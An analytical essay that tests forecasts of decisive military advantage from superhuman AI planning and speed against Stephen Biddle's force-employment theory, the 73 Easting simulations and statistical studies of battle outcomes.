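# Would superhuman planning and speed overcome friction and force employment in war?

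## The forecast of decisive AI advantage and how to test it

Some writers on artificial intelligence forecast that a state with much better AI than its rivals could win a war against any of them quickly and with small losses. Within a few years, the idea has spread from essays by people in and around AI companies to papers on deterrence. In January 2026 a version of it appeared in the official strategy of the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The prospect of such an advantage is also one of the main arguments for racing to build advanced AI.

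Historians and political scientists have long studied how much an army gains from having better weapons. Much of that research finds that how an army fights with what it has matters more than how advanced its equipment is. Other work adds that war is hard to plan, and that enemies change their methods once a new weapon has hurt them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from wars that humans planned and fought. The dispute is over whether these findings still hold when a machine does the planning or the fighting.

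### Some military vocabulary

Force employment is how a military uses the troops and weapons it has, including its doctrine, its tactics and its skill in carrying them out. For example, one commander might try to cross a defended river by sending tanks over the only bridge in a column at noon. Another with the same tanks might pin the defenders down with artillery, fill the valley with smoke and send infantry across upstream at night. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has made the best-known case that such differences explain more about who wins than the quality of the tanks does.

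Neither crossing goes as planned. The boats arrive late, a radio fails, and men who haven't slept for two days miss a turning. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called this friction, meaning the danger, exhaustion, bad information, breakdowns and chance that make simple things difficult in war.

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a drone finds an enemy gun on the far bank of a river, an analyst checks that it isn't a decoy, an officer approves a strike, a battery fires, and the drone checks whether the gun is still there.

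Soldiers also divide war into levels by scale. The fight for the river bank is tactical. Combining the crossing with air strikes, supply and other attacks to trap the enemy's army is operational. The strategic level concerns what the war is for, and whether trapping that army makes the enemy government concede what the attacker wants. An army can do well at one level and badly at the next one up, and much of the argument over AI is about how far success at one level carries over to the next.

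### The forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the most quoted writer on this subject. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that whoever leads in superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything) would have a decisive military advantage. He reasoned that billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons development in a few years, and robot factories would mass-produce the weapons.

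He takes the 1991 Gulf War to show how much advantage a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology gives, and says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as much. His separate claim that "mere months" might be enough depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it in a few months. The weapons he has in mind for that case are hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and engineered pathogens. Neither argument relies on better war plans or faster commanders. He grants that "many frictions" could slow things down, but he means obstacles to scientific and industrial progress, not Clausewitz's friction.

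*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It gives the comparison one sentence and no supporting history. The paper focuses mainly on what follows if rivals believe the comparison. A state that expects to end up like the Aztecs has a reason to sabotage the leading AI project first, and the paper proposes a system of deterrence based on that threat.

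Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", referring to the democracies' victory in the Cold War rather than to the Gulf War. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, count Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks among the sources for what they call the dominance doctrine. On their reading, it has three steps. AI that automates AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close; the leader converts that lead into military power; and it then disarms everyone else with little loss to itself, by threat or by force. Amadori and colleagues document the second step mostly with a list of weapons that AI might invent. Military history can help assess that step, so it makes sense to assume the predicted lead in AI and ask how much military power it would bring.

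Military writers reached similar conclusions in 2026 by different reasoning. The bluntest is James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, who predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that after 2030 AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the early engagements that matter most. He expects any country to lose if it insists on keeping humans "in the loop", where a person approves each action, or keeps them "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in. In his scenario, thousands of drone swarms attack at once while the software rewrites itself from what it has just learned, faster than any staff could follow. Officers would do their work beforehand, in a statement of the commander's intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages.

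The present-day evidence Lacey offers is narrower. Smart Maven, the US military's targeting software, made targeting five times faster, and adding Anthropic's Claude model made it another ten times faster. By his account, this made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. These figures describe a kill chain and don't settle who wins a war. Lacey's claim also differs from Aschenbrenner's. He pictures two sides that both have advanced AI, and he thinks horrific losses may exhaust both before either wins decisively. He forecasts that the slower side will lose, but not that the faster side will win with few losses.

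*AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) reports that a research team examined how staffs built around AI agents would handle three scenarios, including a Chinese landing on Taiwan, and found that the best design kept humans in continuous feedback loops with the software. Lacey's prediction could still hold, since it concerns AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, but the finding shows how much his case depends on machines that don't exist yet. The case against human review is strongest in cyber defence, where nothing has to move physically. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives the example of an attacker whose AI turns a software flaw into a weapon within minutes while the defender's patch waits for human approval.

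The US government has adopted the emphasis on speed, if not the whole forecast. The first rule of the AI strategy in the Department of War's (2026) memorandum of 9 January is "speed wins". The Secretary wants cycle times measured as decisive variables and the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He considers the risks of "imperfect alignment" smaller than those of moving too slowly. One of the strategy's seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the kill chain.

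As of December 2026, the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can often do a day or more of a skilled programmer's work unaided, and they have settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing part of the research there. It is less clear how close they are to the superhuman military planning that these writers assume. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, lists among the main technical uncertainties what would enable AI to exceed humans at devising strategy and courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff compares before its commander chooses.

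Lacey responds to doubters that the timelines in *Situational Awareness* have held up remarkably well. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The military forecast concerns what happens after superintelligence, so it cannot yet be checked against events, and a good record on data centres supports it only modestly.

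### What would count as decisive

The forecasters use "decisive" loosely. Here, decisive military advantage means a lead so large that its holder could defeat any rival without unacceptable losses, whatever the rival did, including threatening nuclear retaliation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive AI advantage. First, superintelligence must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep roughly level, or see where the project was heading and stop it. Second, the new capability must undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Otherwise, the United States might be able to win an all-out war with China and still not start one for fear of losing a major city. Katzke and Futerman assume AI would meet these conditions in order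 to show that a race on such terms would be self-defeating. They don't try to show that it would meet them, so the paper isn't evidence that such an advantage is possible.

There is reason to doubt each condition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt, in which case the first condition would fail. On the second, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines an even more ambitious notion, decisive strategic advantage, in which a state gets its way across every instrument of power and keeps that position indefinitely. To achieve this, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

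Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. Subnuclear dominance falls short of decisive military advantage as defined above, but it would still be enormously valuable. A state could rout a rival's army in every battle and still have to stop once the rival was ready to use its nuclear missiles. So whether AI would win battles with few losses is a separate question from whether it would overturn nuclear deterrence.

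Few people have estimated the probability of a decisive AI advantage. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a state which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question replied under the post with an estimate of less than 10%, arguing that almost no imagined capability would reliably remove a rival's ability to strike back. Neither gives a calculation, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how much two people who have thought about the question can disagree.

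### Four routes to advantage

The forecasts run together several ways in which better AI might win wars.

One predicted source of advantage is better plans. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says planning now takes months and produces binders of static options. AI agents would instead draw up courses of action, run large numbers of them through physics-based simulations and revise them as conditions changed. Scale sells such systems to the Pentagon, so its description is partly a sales pitch, but it is also the clearest account of the mechanism. The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* adds that an AI adviser could reduce the groupthink and favour-seeking that distort what human staffs tell their commander.

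Another is faster decisions, which would raise a side's tempo, the speed at which it decides and acts relative to its opponent. Scale compares the advantage to a game of chess in which one player makes three moves for every one by the other, and expects AI agents to eliminate the pauses in military activity that Clausewitz sought to explain. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes slow decisions to a staff system that dates back to Napoleon, and credits AI with cutting some decisions from days to minutes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, has told senators that the spread of technology is already speeding up war and reducing the time American leaders have to decide. He described this as a pressure the United States faces as well as one it might impose on others.

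A third possibility is greater numbers of machines. This is half of Aschenbrenner's argument, which includes billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Building more machines may not require superintelligence. Lacey notes that Ukraine, with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, already produces eight million drones a year.

The last route is new kinds of weapon, such as sensors that expose submarines throughout the ocean, cyberweapons that destroy a country's infrastructure in a single attack, and effective missile defences. Pruet and colleagues illustrate the scale by supposing that AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster from 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines the US Navy is building now would face detection methods that would otherwise have arrived only after their planned retirement.

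The discussion here is mainly about better plans and faster decisions. These could come first, because they work with the weapons an army already owns and don't have to wait for factories, and militaries are paying for them now. Past wars also provide the most evidence about them, but are a poor guide to weapons that nobody has invented. Aschenbrenner's case rests on weapons and numbers, however, so much of it would remain even if the claims for planning and speed were completely refuted.

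### Five claims to test

Planning and speed would bring quick victory with few losses only if five claims are all true. If the claims were independent, each would need a probability of about 87% to give an overall chance of 50% (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). They aren't fully independent, because a very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once. Great strength in one might also make up for weakness in another, so the required probabilities are lower. Still, a forecaster who finds each claim merely probable shouldn't be confident in the conclusion.

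1. Plans get much better. The machine's plan has to beat the plan of a competent human staff against an enemy who is trying to wreck it, which is a different thing from producing the same plan sooner. The claim is in trouble if commanders in past wars mostly lacked information, or luck, and not cleverness.

2. Speed matters. In chess a move takes effect the instant the player makes it, and three moves to one would be crushing. Troops, shells and fuel take time to travel. How much of an operation's length consists of people making up their minds is something one can go and measure.

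3. Opponents cannot adapt in time. The Department of War wants to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and Katzke and Futerman's first condition makes a similar demand of whole states. What counts is the adaptation window, the time between the first use of a new method and the point at which the opponent has an effective answer to it. The advantage lasts only if the leader can win, or bring in the next method, before that window closes.

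4. Machines can carry out the plans. A brilliant plan in the hands of a clumsy army is still a clumsy attack. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on assimilation and less on the technology, and compared an unprepared force to a man at a feast who can't open his jaw. Even Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a policy brief from a company with models to sell, gives the advantage to whichever military reorganises fastest around human-machine teams, ahead of the one with the most impressive models. That is nearly Biddle's argument about force employment. It can also cut the other way: if AI supplies the tactics and the skill as well as the plan, then AI is a form of force employment, and the historical finding that usually counts against technological forecasts would favour the side that has it.

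5. Battlefield success brings victory. Here the most aggressive of the forecasters gives ground himself. After the swarms have done their work, Lacey writes, the loser may refuse to accept defeat, and then someone has to send soldiers to take and hold the land.

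## Why the same weapons produce different results

Aschenbrenner's main example of the value of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. After about six weeks of bombing, the ground forces needed only a few days. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 deaths among 795,000 coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in its lopsided victory in the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat data, military medical staff had reportedly told the Defense Secretary in December 1990 to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 deaths.

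The usual explanation was the Coalition's new weapons. Biddle accepted that they mattered, but argued that against a more competent army the Coalition would probably have lost at least as many people as the forecasters feared. He later developed the argument into a general theory of land warfare in *Military Power* (2004).

### Exposure and the modern system

Biddle's theory covers fairly intense land wars over territory, and it starts from firepower. By 1914 artillery and machine guns had become so deadly that moving massed troops across open ground was suicidal. Weapons have improved enormously since then, but he thinks the improvements have mainly increased the distance at which exposure is fatal.

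Firepower kills only what somebody can find and hit. A machine gun that could destroy a battalion walking across a field can do little to eight men in a ditch, and a gun with twice the range can't do much more. So an army can make its enemy's weapons less effective by giving the enemy less to shoot at. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had worked out how to do this, and Biddle calls their methods the modern system.

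Troops use cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which only hides them. They spread out so that one shell kills few of them. Small groups choose their own routes, because a battalion moving together can't follow the folds of the ground. Some groups fire while others move. This suppressive fire helps even when it hits nobody, because defenders shoot less when they keep their heads down. Biddle, Hinkle and Fischerkeller (1999), in *Skill and Technology in Modern Warfare*, put the drop in their rate of fire at a factor of ten or more. Infantry, tanks and artillery also work together to make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, tank crews see badly and need infantry to deal with men hiding nearby with rockets.

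In the attack, these methods let soldiers reach an enemy they could not reach by marching at him. Biddle and colleagues estimate that attackers who use the ground well can often get within a few hundred metres of a typical position without long exposure to its direct fire, even on the open North German Plain. Commanders also thin out their forces along most of the front and mass them on one narrow stretch. If the attack breaks through there, the attackers push on into the enemy's rear, where the headquarters and supply columns are.

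The defender's version of the modern system relies on depth. The defender scatters small hidden positions over many kilometres and holds a good part of the force in reserve, because a single strong line is easier to find, shell and break. The attackers have to fight through one position after another, losing men and order as they go, while the reserves move to the threatened stretch and counterattack. The defender expects to lose some ground at first and take it back later.

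Numbers matter in this theory too, but only if the soldiers survive long enough to fight. A large force that crosses open ground together mostly gives the enemy more targets.

New weapons make hiding and dispersing harder, but still useful. When weapons reached two to five kilometres, only front-line units had to hide and disperse, and the troops behind them could gather in the open. Aircraft and long-range missiles can now reach a whole theatre of war, so supply units and reserves have to hide and disperse as well. The longer range has made armies far more vulnerable if they can't keep this up, but only a little more vulnerable if they can.

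### Why many armies fail to master it

None of these methods is secret. Biddle and colleagues attribute the difficulty of using them mostly to coordination. Thousands of junior commanders each need a plan fitted to a particular hedge or gully, whereas older armies could drill everyone in the same formation. Suppressive fire has to continue until just before the assault troops would run into it, but no assault keeps exactly to its timetable. Dispersed soldiers often can't see their officers or one another, which weakens both their courage and their officers' control.

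Other obstacles are political. Defence in depth means letting the enemy into one's own towns, which is hard for a government to promise its voters. During the Cold War, West Germany insisted that NATO defend it close to the border. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to distrust captains who act on their own judgement. Conscripts who serve for a year may never have time to learn the necessary skills. An army can buy new tanks much faster than it can change these conditions.

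### Two comparisons from the world wars

Biddle and colleagues looked for battles whose results a count of weapons would mispredict. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British used tanks on a large scale for the first time, against German infantry with no training in fighting them. The two German regiments in the comparison lost almost 85 percent of their men on the first day. The German army then spent about 39 weeks retraining gunners to aim directly at tanks and infantrymen to throw grenades at the engines and shoot at the vision slits.

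At Amiens in August 1918, the Allies attacked with about as many tanks per yard of front as at Cambrai, and with nine times the Germans' firepower instead of about three times. Despite the Allies' greater advantage in firepower, the Germans did better than at Cambrai. They lost about 66 percent of their men, and the share of Allied tanks lost on the first day rose from 15 percent to more than 45 percent. The Allies still took their objectives, though not until after midnight. So better German methods reduced the damage done by the new weapon but didn't eliminate it.

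The second case is from Normandy in July 1944, where three American divisions attacked side by side through the same hedgerows. The 82nd Airborne had about half the troops and half the artillery of the 90th Infantry Division, and no tanks, but it had much better training and three months of combat behind it. It took ground more than one and a half times as fast as the 90th and suffered little more than half as many casualties for the same amount of ground. Three divisions in one battle can't establish a general rule, and other scholars have since tested the theory statistically on many more battles.

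### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle thought that neither technology nor Iraqi incompetence alone could explain the Coalition's low losses in the Gulf War. The bombing did not destroy the Iraqi army. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived it, and the crews of at least 600 tanks and 600 other vehicles fought back. For comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better American tanks don't explain the low losses either, because the US Marines drove mostly 1960s models and lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its new M1A1s. Iraqi incompetence can't fully explain them, since Israel's enemies in 1967 were also much less skilled than the Israelis and still inflicted far heavier losses.

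His alternative is that skill and technology interact, so advanced weapons help mainly when a skilled user meets an opponent who makes mistakes. He tested this on a battle fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. Three company-sized units of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, near a map grid line called 73 Easting. One of the three, under Captain H. R. McMaster, destroyed 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. The Americans lost one Bradley, a lightly armoured troop carrier, to Iraqi fire and another to friendly fire.

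The Iraqis fought, but badly. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles on flat desert, which showed the Americans where to aim and gave no protection. US crews watched rounds pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Guard's outposts also sent no warning. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many were underground when the American tanks opened fire. In one sector, the Americans saw no return fire for about 18 minutes.

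### Refighting the battle on a computer

Researchers surveyed the 73 Easting battlefield soon after the fighting, interviewed the participants and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. In *73 Easting Battle Replication*, Christenson and Zirkle (1992) used that record to recreate the battle in Janus, a US Army combat simulation that tracks individual weapons and includes an element of chance. The American side had 68 vehicles: 28 M1A1 tanks, 37 Bradleys and 3 fire-support vehicles.

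Biddle then varied five things. Two were Iraqi mistakes: positions above ground and outposts that gave no warning. Two were American technologies: the M1A1's thermal sights, which showed heat through the sand, and the control of the air that had driven Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. The fifth was a mistake the Americans had avoided, a straggling advance in which nine lines of vehicles arrived three kilometres apart. He kept everything else fixed, including the vehicles' routes.

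| Iraqi mistakes | US technology | US advance | US vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the historical case) | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Compact | 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Compact | Almost 50 |
| No warning only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Compact | 5 |
| Poor positions only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Compact | About 2 |
| Poor positions only | Air supremacy only | Compact | 39 |
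| Both | Air supremacy only | Compact | 16 |
| Both | Neither | Compact | 40 |
| Both | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Straggling | More than 25 |

With both Iraqi mistakes corrected, American losses rose from 2 vehicles to almost 50, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights had given the Americans a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres, but the sights helped only when there was a tank to see. A properly dug-in crew keeps the whole tank below ground while the commander looks out of the hatch, and drives up a ramp to fire only after spotting a target. The shooting therefore began at short range, where the sights helped much less.

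Correcting only one mistake did the Iraqis almost no good, because an attacker with both technologies could exploit the other. If they dug in well but had no warning, the Americans caught them out of their vehicles. If they had warning but sat behind heaps of sand, the Americans shot them from farther away than the Iraqis could see.

When the Americans had less technology, the Iraqis could make mistakes and still destroy American vehicles. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 16 vehicles to a defence that made both mistakes and 39 to one that made only the first. Without thermal sights or control of the air, they lost 40 even to the defence that made both. The straggling advance led to heavy losses despite every advantage in equipment, because the Americans arrived a few at a time and couldn't kill enough defenders before coming into view.

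The new equipment saved 38 vehicles against the careless defence, cutting losses from 40 to 2. Biddle published no run with the older technology against the careful defence, but the Americans had only 68 vehicles to lose, so the new equipment can't have saved more than about 20 there. If the effects of skill and technology simply added together, it would have saved about the same number against both defences.

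There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the analyst changes the settings, so the careful defenders are in effect US-quality troops in Iraqi vehicles. That is a much bigger change than better dug-in positions and a working radio. The routes are also fixed, whereas a real commander who had lost a dozen vehicles in a few minutes would presumably have stopped and called for artillery, so a loss of almost 50 is probably too high.

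The result also depends heavily on whether dug-in vehicles stay hidden until a target appears. When the Army ran its own version of the battle, it assumed that dug-in Iraqi tanks kept their turrets above ground throughout, and its results looked much more like Biddle's runs with one mistake left in. Christenson and Zirkle, whose published figures average only three runs of each case, emphasized technology. When they gave both sides thermal sights, the Iraqis destroyed nearly two vehicles for each one they lost, even in their historical positions. When only the Americans had the sights, turning the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made little difference. But they also noted that hiding the vehicles until a target appeared produced much better results for Iraq.

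Daniels and Petty (2012), in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, later simulated the battle with different software and had trouble reproducing the real outcome, because their simulated Iraqis kept destroying too many American vehicles. To match history, they had to cut the hit rate of the T-72's gun to a tenth of its original value and that of the Iraqi troop carriers' gun to a quarter. They had also limited both sides' vision to 1,000 metres, which removed most of the range advantage that decided the Janus runs. The Janus runs thus reproduced the historical result mainly through better American sights, while Daniels and Petty's model did so mainly through poor Iraqi marksmanship. The direction of Biddle's finding therefore seems more secure than its size.

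### The training centre and the widening gap

Some of the best support comes from exercises with real soldiers. At the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, visiting units with M1A1 tanks have fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that simulates an enemy with Soviet-made T-72s, the type the Republican Guard had. The resident force almost always won. Biddle cites an account of one tank unit that won in Iraq and then lost heavily in the Mojave. Its soldiers were presumably as skilled as before, but they faced a better opponent.

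Biddle and colleagues concede that the resident force is an elite unit that fights on the same ground day after day. No real defender would have quite that advantage, so the exercises don't show that skill normally beats technology, only that better tanks don't guarantee a victory with few losses over a very good opponent.

Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less in a war between armies of equal skill. On this evidence, the value of a lead in technology varies. In the simulation, American forces with the same equipment lost 2 vehicles against one defence and almost 50 against another. If AI improves weapons and sensors much as earlier technology did, a state that leads in AI should expect to rout badly trained armies and make more modest gains against good ones.

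The same table also gives the forecasters some support. A single uncorrected mistake was enough to doom the Iraqi defence, and real armies make mistakes constantly. Biddle wrote that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the more nearly perfect the defence has to be. An AI system that watched a whole front and picked out every careless unit would raise that standard again, perhaps beyond what any human army could meet. There would still be a gap between armies that met the standard and armies that didn't, but every army without such a system would fall short.

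### The critics

*International Security*, which had published the article, carried three critical replies in 1997. Biddle answered them in his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). By his account, Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough for a one-sided win. Press cited the Burqan oil field as evidence that skill was enough, because Marines without advanced equipment beat off an Iraqi attack there without loss. His evidence for technology was the fighting at Wadi al Batin, where he held that Iraqi tanks couldn't penetrate the M1's armour even at very close range.

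Biddle replied that armies have often repelled attacks with few losses, so Burqan is a poor guide to the much harder job of assaulting prepared positions, which Coalition forces mostly had to do. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits in all, which is terrible shooting at point-blank range. They still knocked out four M1s by hitting the thinner side and rear armour, and better troops would have deliberately sought such shots.

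Biddle also objected that Press had changed the question from why Coalition losses were extraordinarily low to why the Coalition won so easily. That is a fair defence of the article, but it helps the sceptics less in the argument over AI. Israel's loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times the Coalition's, yet its victory was still quick and decisive on the battlefield. Someone who expects AI to win wars with acceptable losses only needs it to produce a victory like that one, which Biddle agrees came from a large advantage in skill, without 1991's technology.

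The other critics, Thomas Keaney, who co-wrote the semi-official survey of the air war, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, who wrote together, gave more credit to the bombing, which they thought had left the Iraqis unable to fight properly. They also objected to drawing large conclusions from one short battle. Biddle answered that the Iraqi force blocking the main American advance had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometres, and that the other fights along it went much the same way. He added that Iraqi troops had also been inept in the 1980s against Iran, whose air force was negligible by comparison. In reply to the objection about relying on one battle, he pointed out that the simulation filled only eight of the article's 40 pages.

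The reply about Iraqi ineptitude is convincing. The reply about the eight pages is less convincing, because the central claim is about what the Coalition's weapons would have done against a skilled army, and no skilled army defended Kuwait in 1991. The evidence for that claim comes from the simulation, the training centre and comparisons with older wars.

Mahnken and Watts offered their own explanation, based on Clausewitz's friction and on "situation awareness", meaning how well each side knew what was happening around it. Biddle was sympathetic but thought the explanation too vague to test. Mahnken and Watts also said that a study of 1991 couldn't rule out a later transformation of war by technology. Biddle had said the same in his article, but they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. He thought it should fall on those predicting radical change, because such change was rare.

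Biddle expected continuity partly for a technical reason. In 1999 he and his colleagues wrote that the ability to hit dispersed troops in cover was improving much more slowly than the ability to destroy massed armour in the open. Cheap drones and target-recognition software could close that gap, and the fighting in Ukraine is the obvious place to look for signs of this. If hiding stopped working, skilled armies would lose their protection too.

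## How well the force employment finding holds up

Biddle's account of the Gulf War rests largely on one battle, one training ground and a few comparisons from the world wars. Several researchers have since studied much larger collections of battles and found that counts of troops and weapons are a poor guide to how efficiently an army fights. Their results support the idea that force employment explains the rest, but less directly than people who cite Biddle tend to assume.

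### Biddle's own tests

*Military Power* combines case studies, mathematical models, statistics and simulation. For the case studies, Biddle looked for battles that numbers and technology should have explained easily. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and some of the heaviest bombing of the war, but a German defence many kilometres deep stopped them within three days. In Operation Michael, in March 1918, the Germans attacked the British on the Somme with almost no tanks, in a war whose weapons supposedly favoured the defender, and broke through. Biddle argues that they succeeded because they used modern-system methods while the British had packed too many troops forward. These cases are a fair test of theories that explain battles by numbers and technology, but they can't show how often those theories fail, because Biddle picked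 the battles knowing how they had ended.

Biddle also reported that standard measures of national strength predict the winners of modern wars about as well as a coin flip. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, thought this proved little because governments seldom fight when the result is obvious. The wars that break out are therefore mostly those in which the weaker side has something to offset its weakness, such as a greater willingness to suffer. The same selection would apply to a state with a very large lead in AI. Some rivals would give in without fighting, so the outcomes of the wars that did happen would understate the lead's value.

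### Rich countries, schooling and coups

Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, asked why democracies seem to fight well. From a collection of 381 battles since 1900, compiled for the US Army, they used the 223 with complete enough records. For each battle they calculated the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. This measures how efficiently a side fights, but an inefficient side can still win, as the Soviet Union did against Finland in 1940 while losing more than five men for every Finn.

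The collection has no record of force employment, so Biddle and Long used national traits that should affect whether an army can master difficult tactics: years of schooling, recent coups, and the majority religion as a crude stand-in for culture. Troop numbers, the density of weapons and democracy together explained about 4 percent of the variation in loss ratios. Adding the other traits raised this to 42 percent. Neither troop numbers nor the density of tanks and aircraft had a statistically significant effect.

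The study is weak evidence against the importance of technology because it hardly tested technology's effect. Its weapon variables count both sides' tanks, guns and air sorties together, per soldier. They measure how mechanised a battle was but not which side had better tanks, so they can't be used to estimate the value of a technological lead.

Culture also accounted for most of the explanatory power. Without it, the figure fell from 42 to 8 percent. The two strongest cultural variables covered American attacks on Japanese and North Korean troops and Israeli attacks on Arab troops. Biddle and Long admit that something about those countries other than culture may be responsible.

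The records are also poor. An earlier review had found 48 double-counted entries among 419, and when Biddle and Long checked 33 values against official histories, six were off by at least a fifth. They removed the duplicates, corrected the six values, and argued that random errors tend to hide real patterns and rarely create false ones. That is a good defence of the effects they found, but it also means that errors could have hidden other effects, including those of numbers and weapons.

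Beckley then added one variable, the two sides' income per head, to the same data. In the table below, a negative number means the attacker lost fewer men for each defender lost, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Factor | Biddle and Long | Beckley |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker richer per head | not included | −1.89* |
| Attacker better schooled | −1.13* | −0.26 |
| American attacks on Japanese or North Korean troops | −1.18* | −0.37 |
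| Israeli attacks on Arab troops | −0.78* | −0.18 |
| Attacker had more recent coups | 0.40* | 0.48* |
| Defender had more recent coups | −0.15 | −0.32* |
| Attacker more democratic | 0.36* | 0.72* |
| Share of variation explained | 42% | 46% |

The effects of schooling and of those two culture variables shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while coups were still associated with poor performance. Beckley concluded that economic development is the main source of military effectiveness. He argues that rich countries build more reliable equipment and also produce more skilled soldiers, because they have technicians, managers and enough ammunition to practise with. His account is compatible with Biddle's view that skill matters, but differs on which armies acquire it. His regression can't separate the effect of better tanks from that of better crews.

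The result held when he dropped extreme cases and when he analyzed whole wars between 1898 and 1987 instead of battles. It was less secure when he measured development by energy use or steel output, because those measures lost their significance once the culture variables were included, and the two main culture effects came back.

Beckley's finding somewhat supports the AI forecasters, since a state would presumably field better troops and equipment if AI made its economy several times more productive. But there were also huge income gaps between opponents in past wars. Americans in 1950 were about twenty times richer than the Chinese, and in one 1951 offensive Chinese troops lost about seven men for each American lost, yet the Korean War ended close to where it had begun.

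### Who wins, and a direct test of the modern system

Numbers matter more for who wins than for loss ratios. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and concluded that superior numbers had mattered throughout. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states and found capability the most reliable. These results are compatible with the finding on loss ratios, because a large army that fights badly can lose many more men than its enemy and still outlast it. They also suggest that AI's effect on the number of machines a state can field may matter as much as its effect on plans.

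The studies described so far did not directly measure armies' use of the modern system. Grauer and Horowitz (2012), in *What Determines Military Victory?*, tried to do so by coding how closely armies had followed it, and their results favoured Biddle's theory. Horowitz had criticised Biddle's book in 2005, which makes the result a little more persuasive.

However, their method leaves out long stretches of indecisive fighting, because they chose battles that had proved decisive, which nobody could have known beforehand. It also leaves out the winner's losses, because they coded each battle simply as a victory or a defeat. In 1979, for example, China won the battle of Lang Son against Vietnam but lost so many men that it decided not to go on to Hanoi.

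### Gradual change since 1945

For *Ground Combat*, Connable (2025), a retired Marine intelligence officer, coded 423 engagements from 2003 to 2022 and compared them with about twenty cases from the Second World War. He found that fighting on land had changed gradually. Tanks, artillery and infantry remained central, terrain still limited which weapons an army could use and at what range, and defenders still dug in, laid mines and counterattacked.

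Connable also collected failed predictions. In the late 1960s General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, predicted that computers and data links would let the army almost immediately destroy anything it located. Connable sees the excitement over drones as the latest version of that hope. According to a review for the Modern War Institute, he grants that drones have worked in small attacks, such as destroying short trench lines, but says they haven't yet made a large breakthrough possible.

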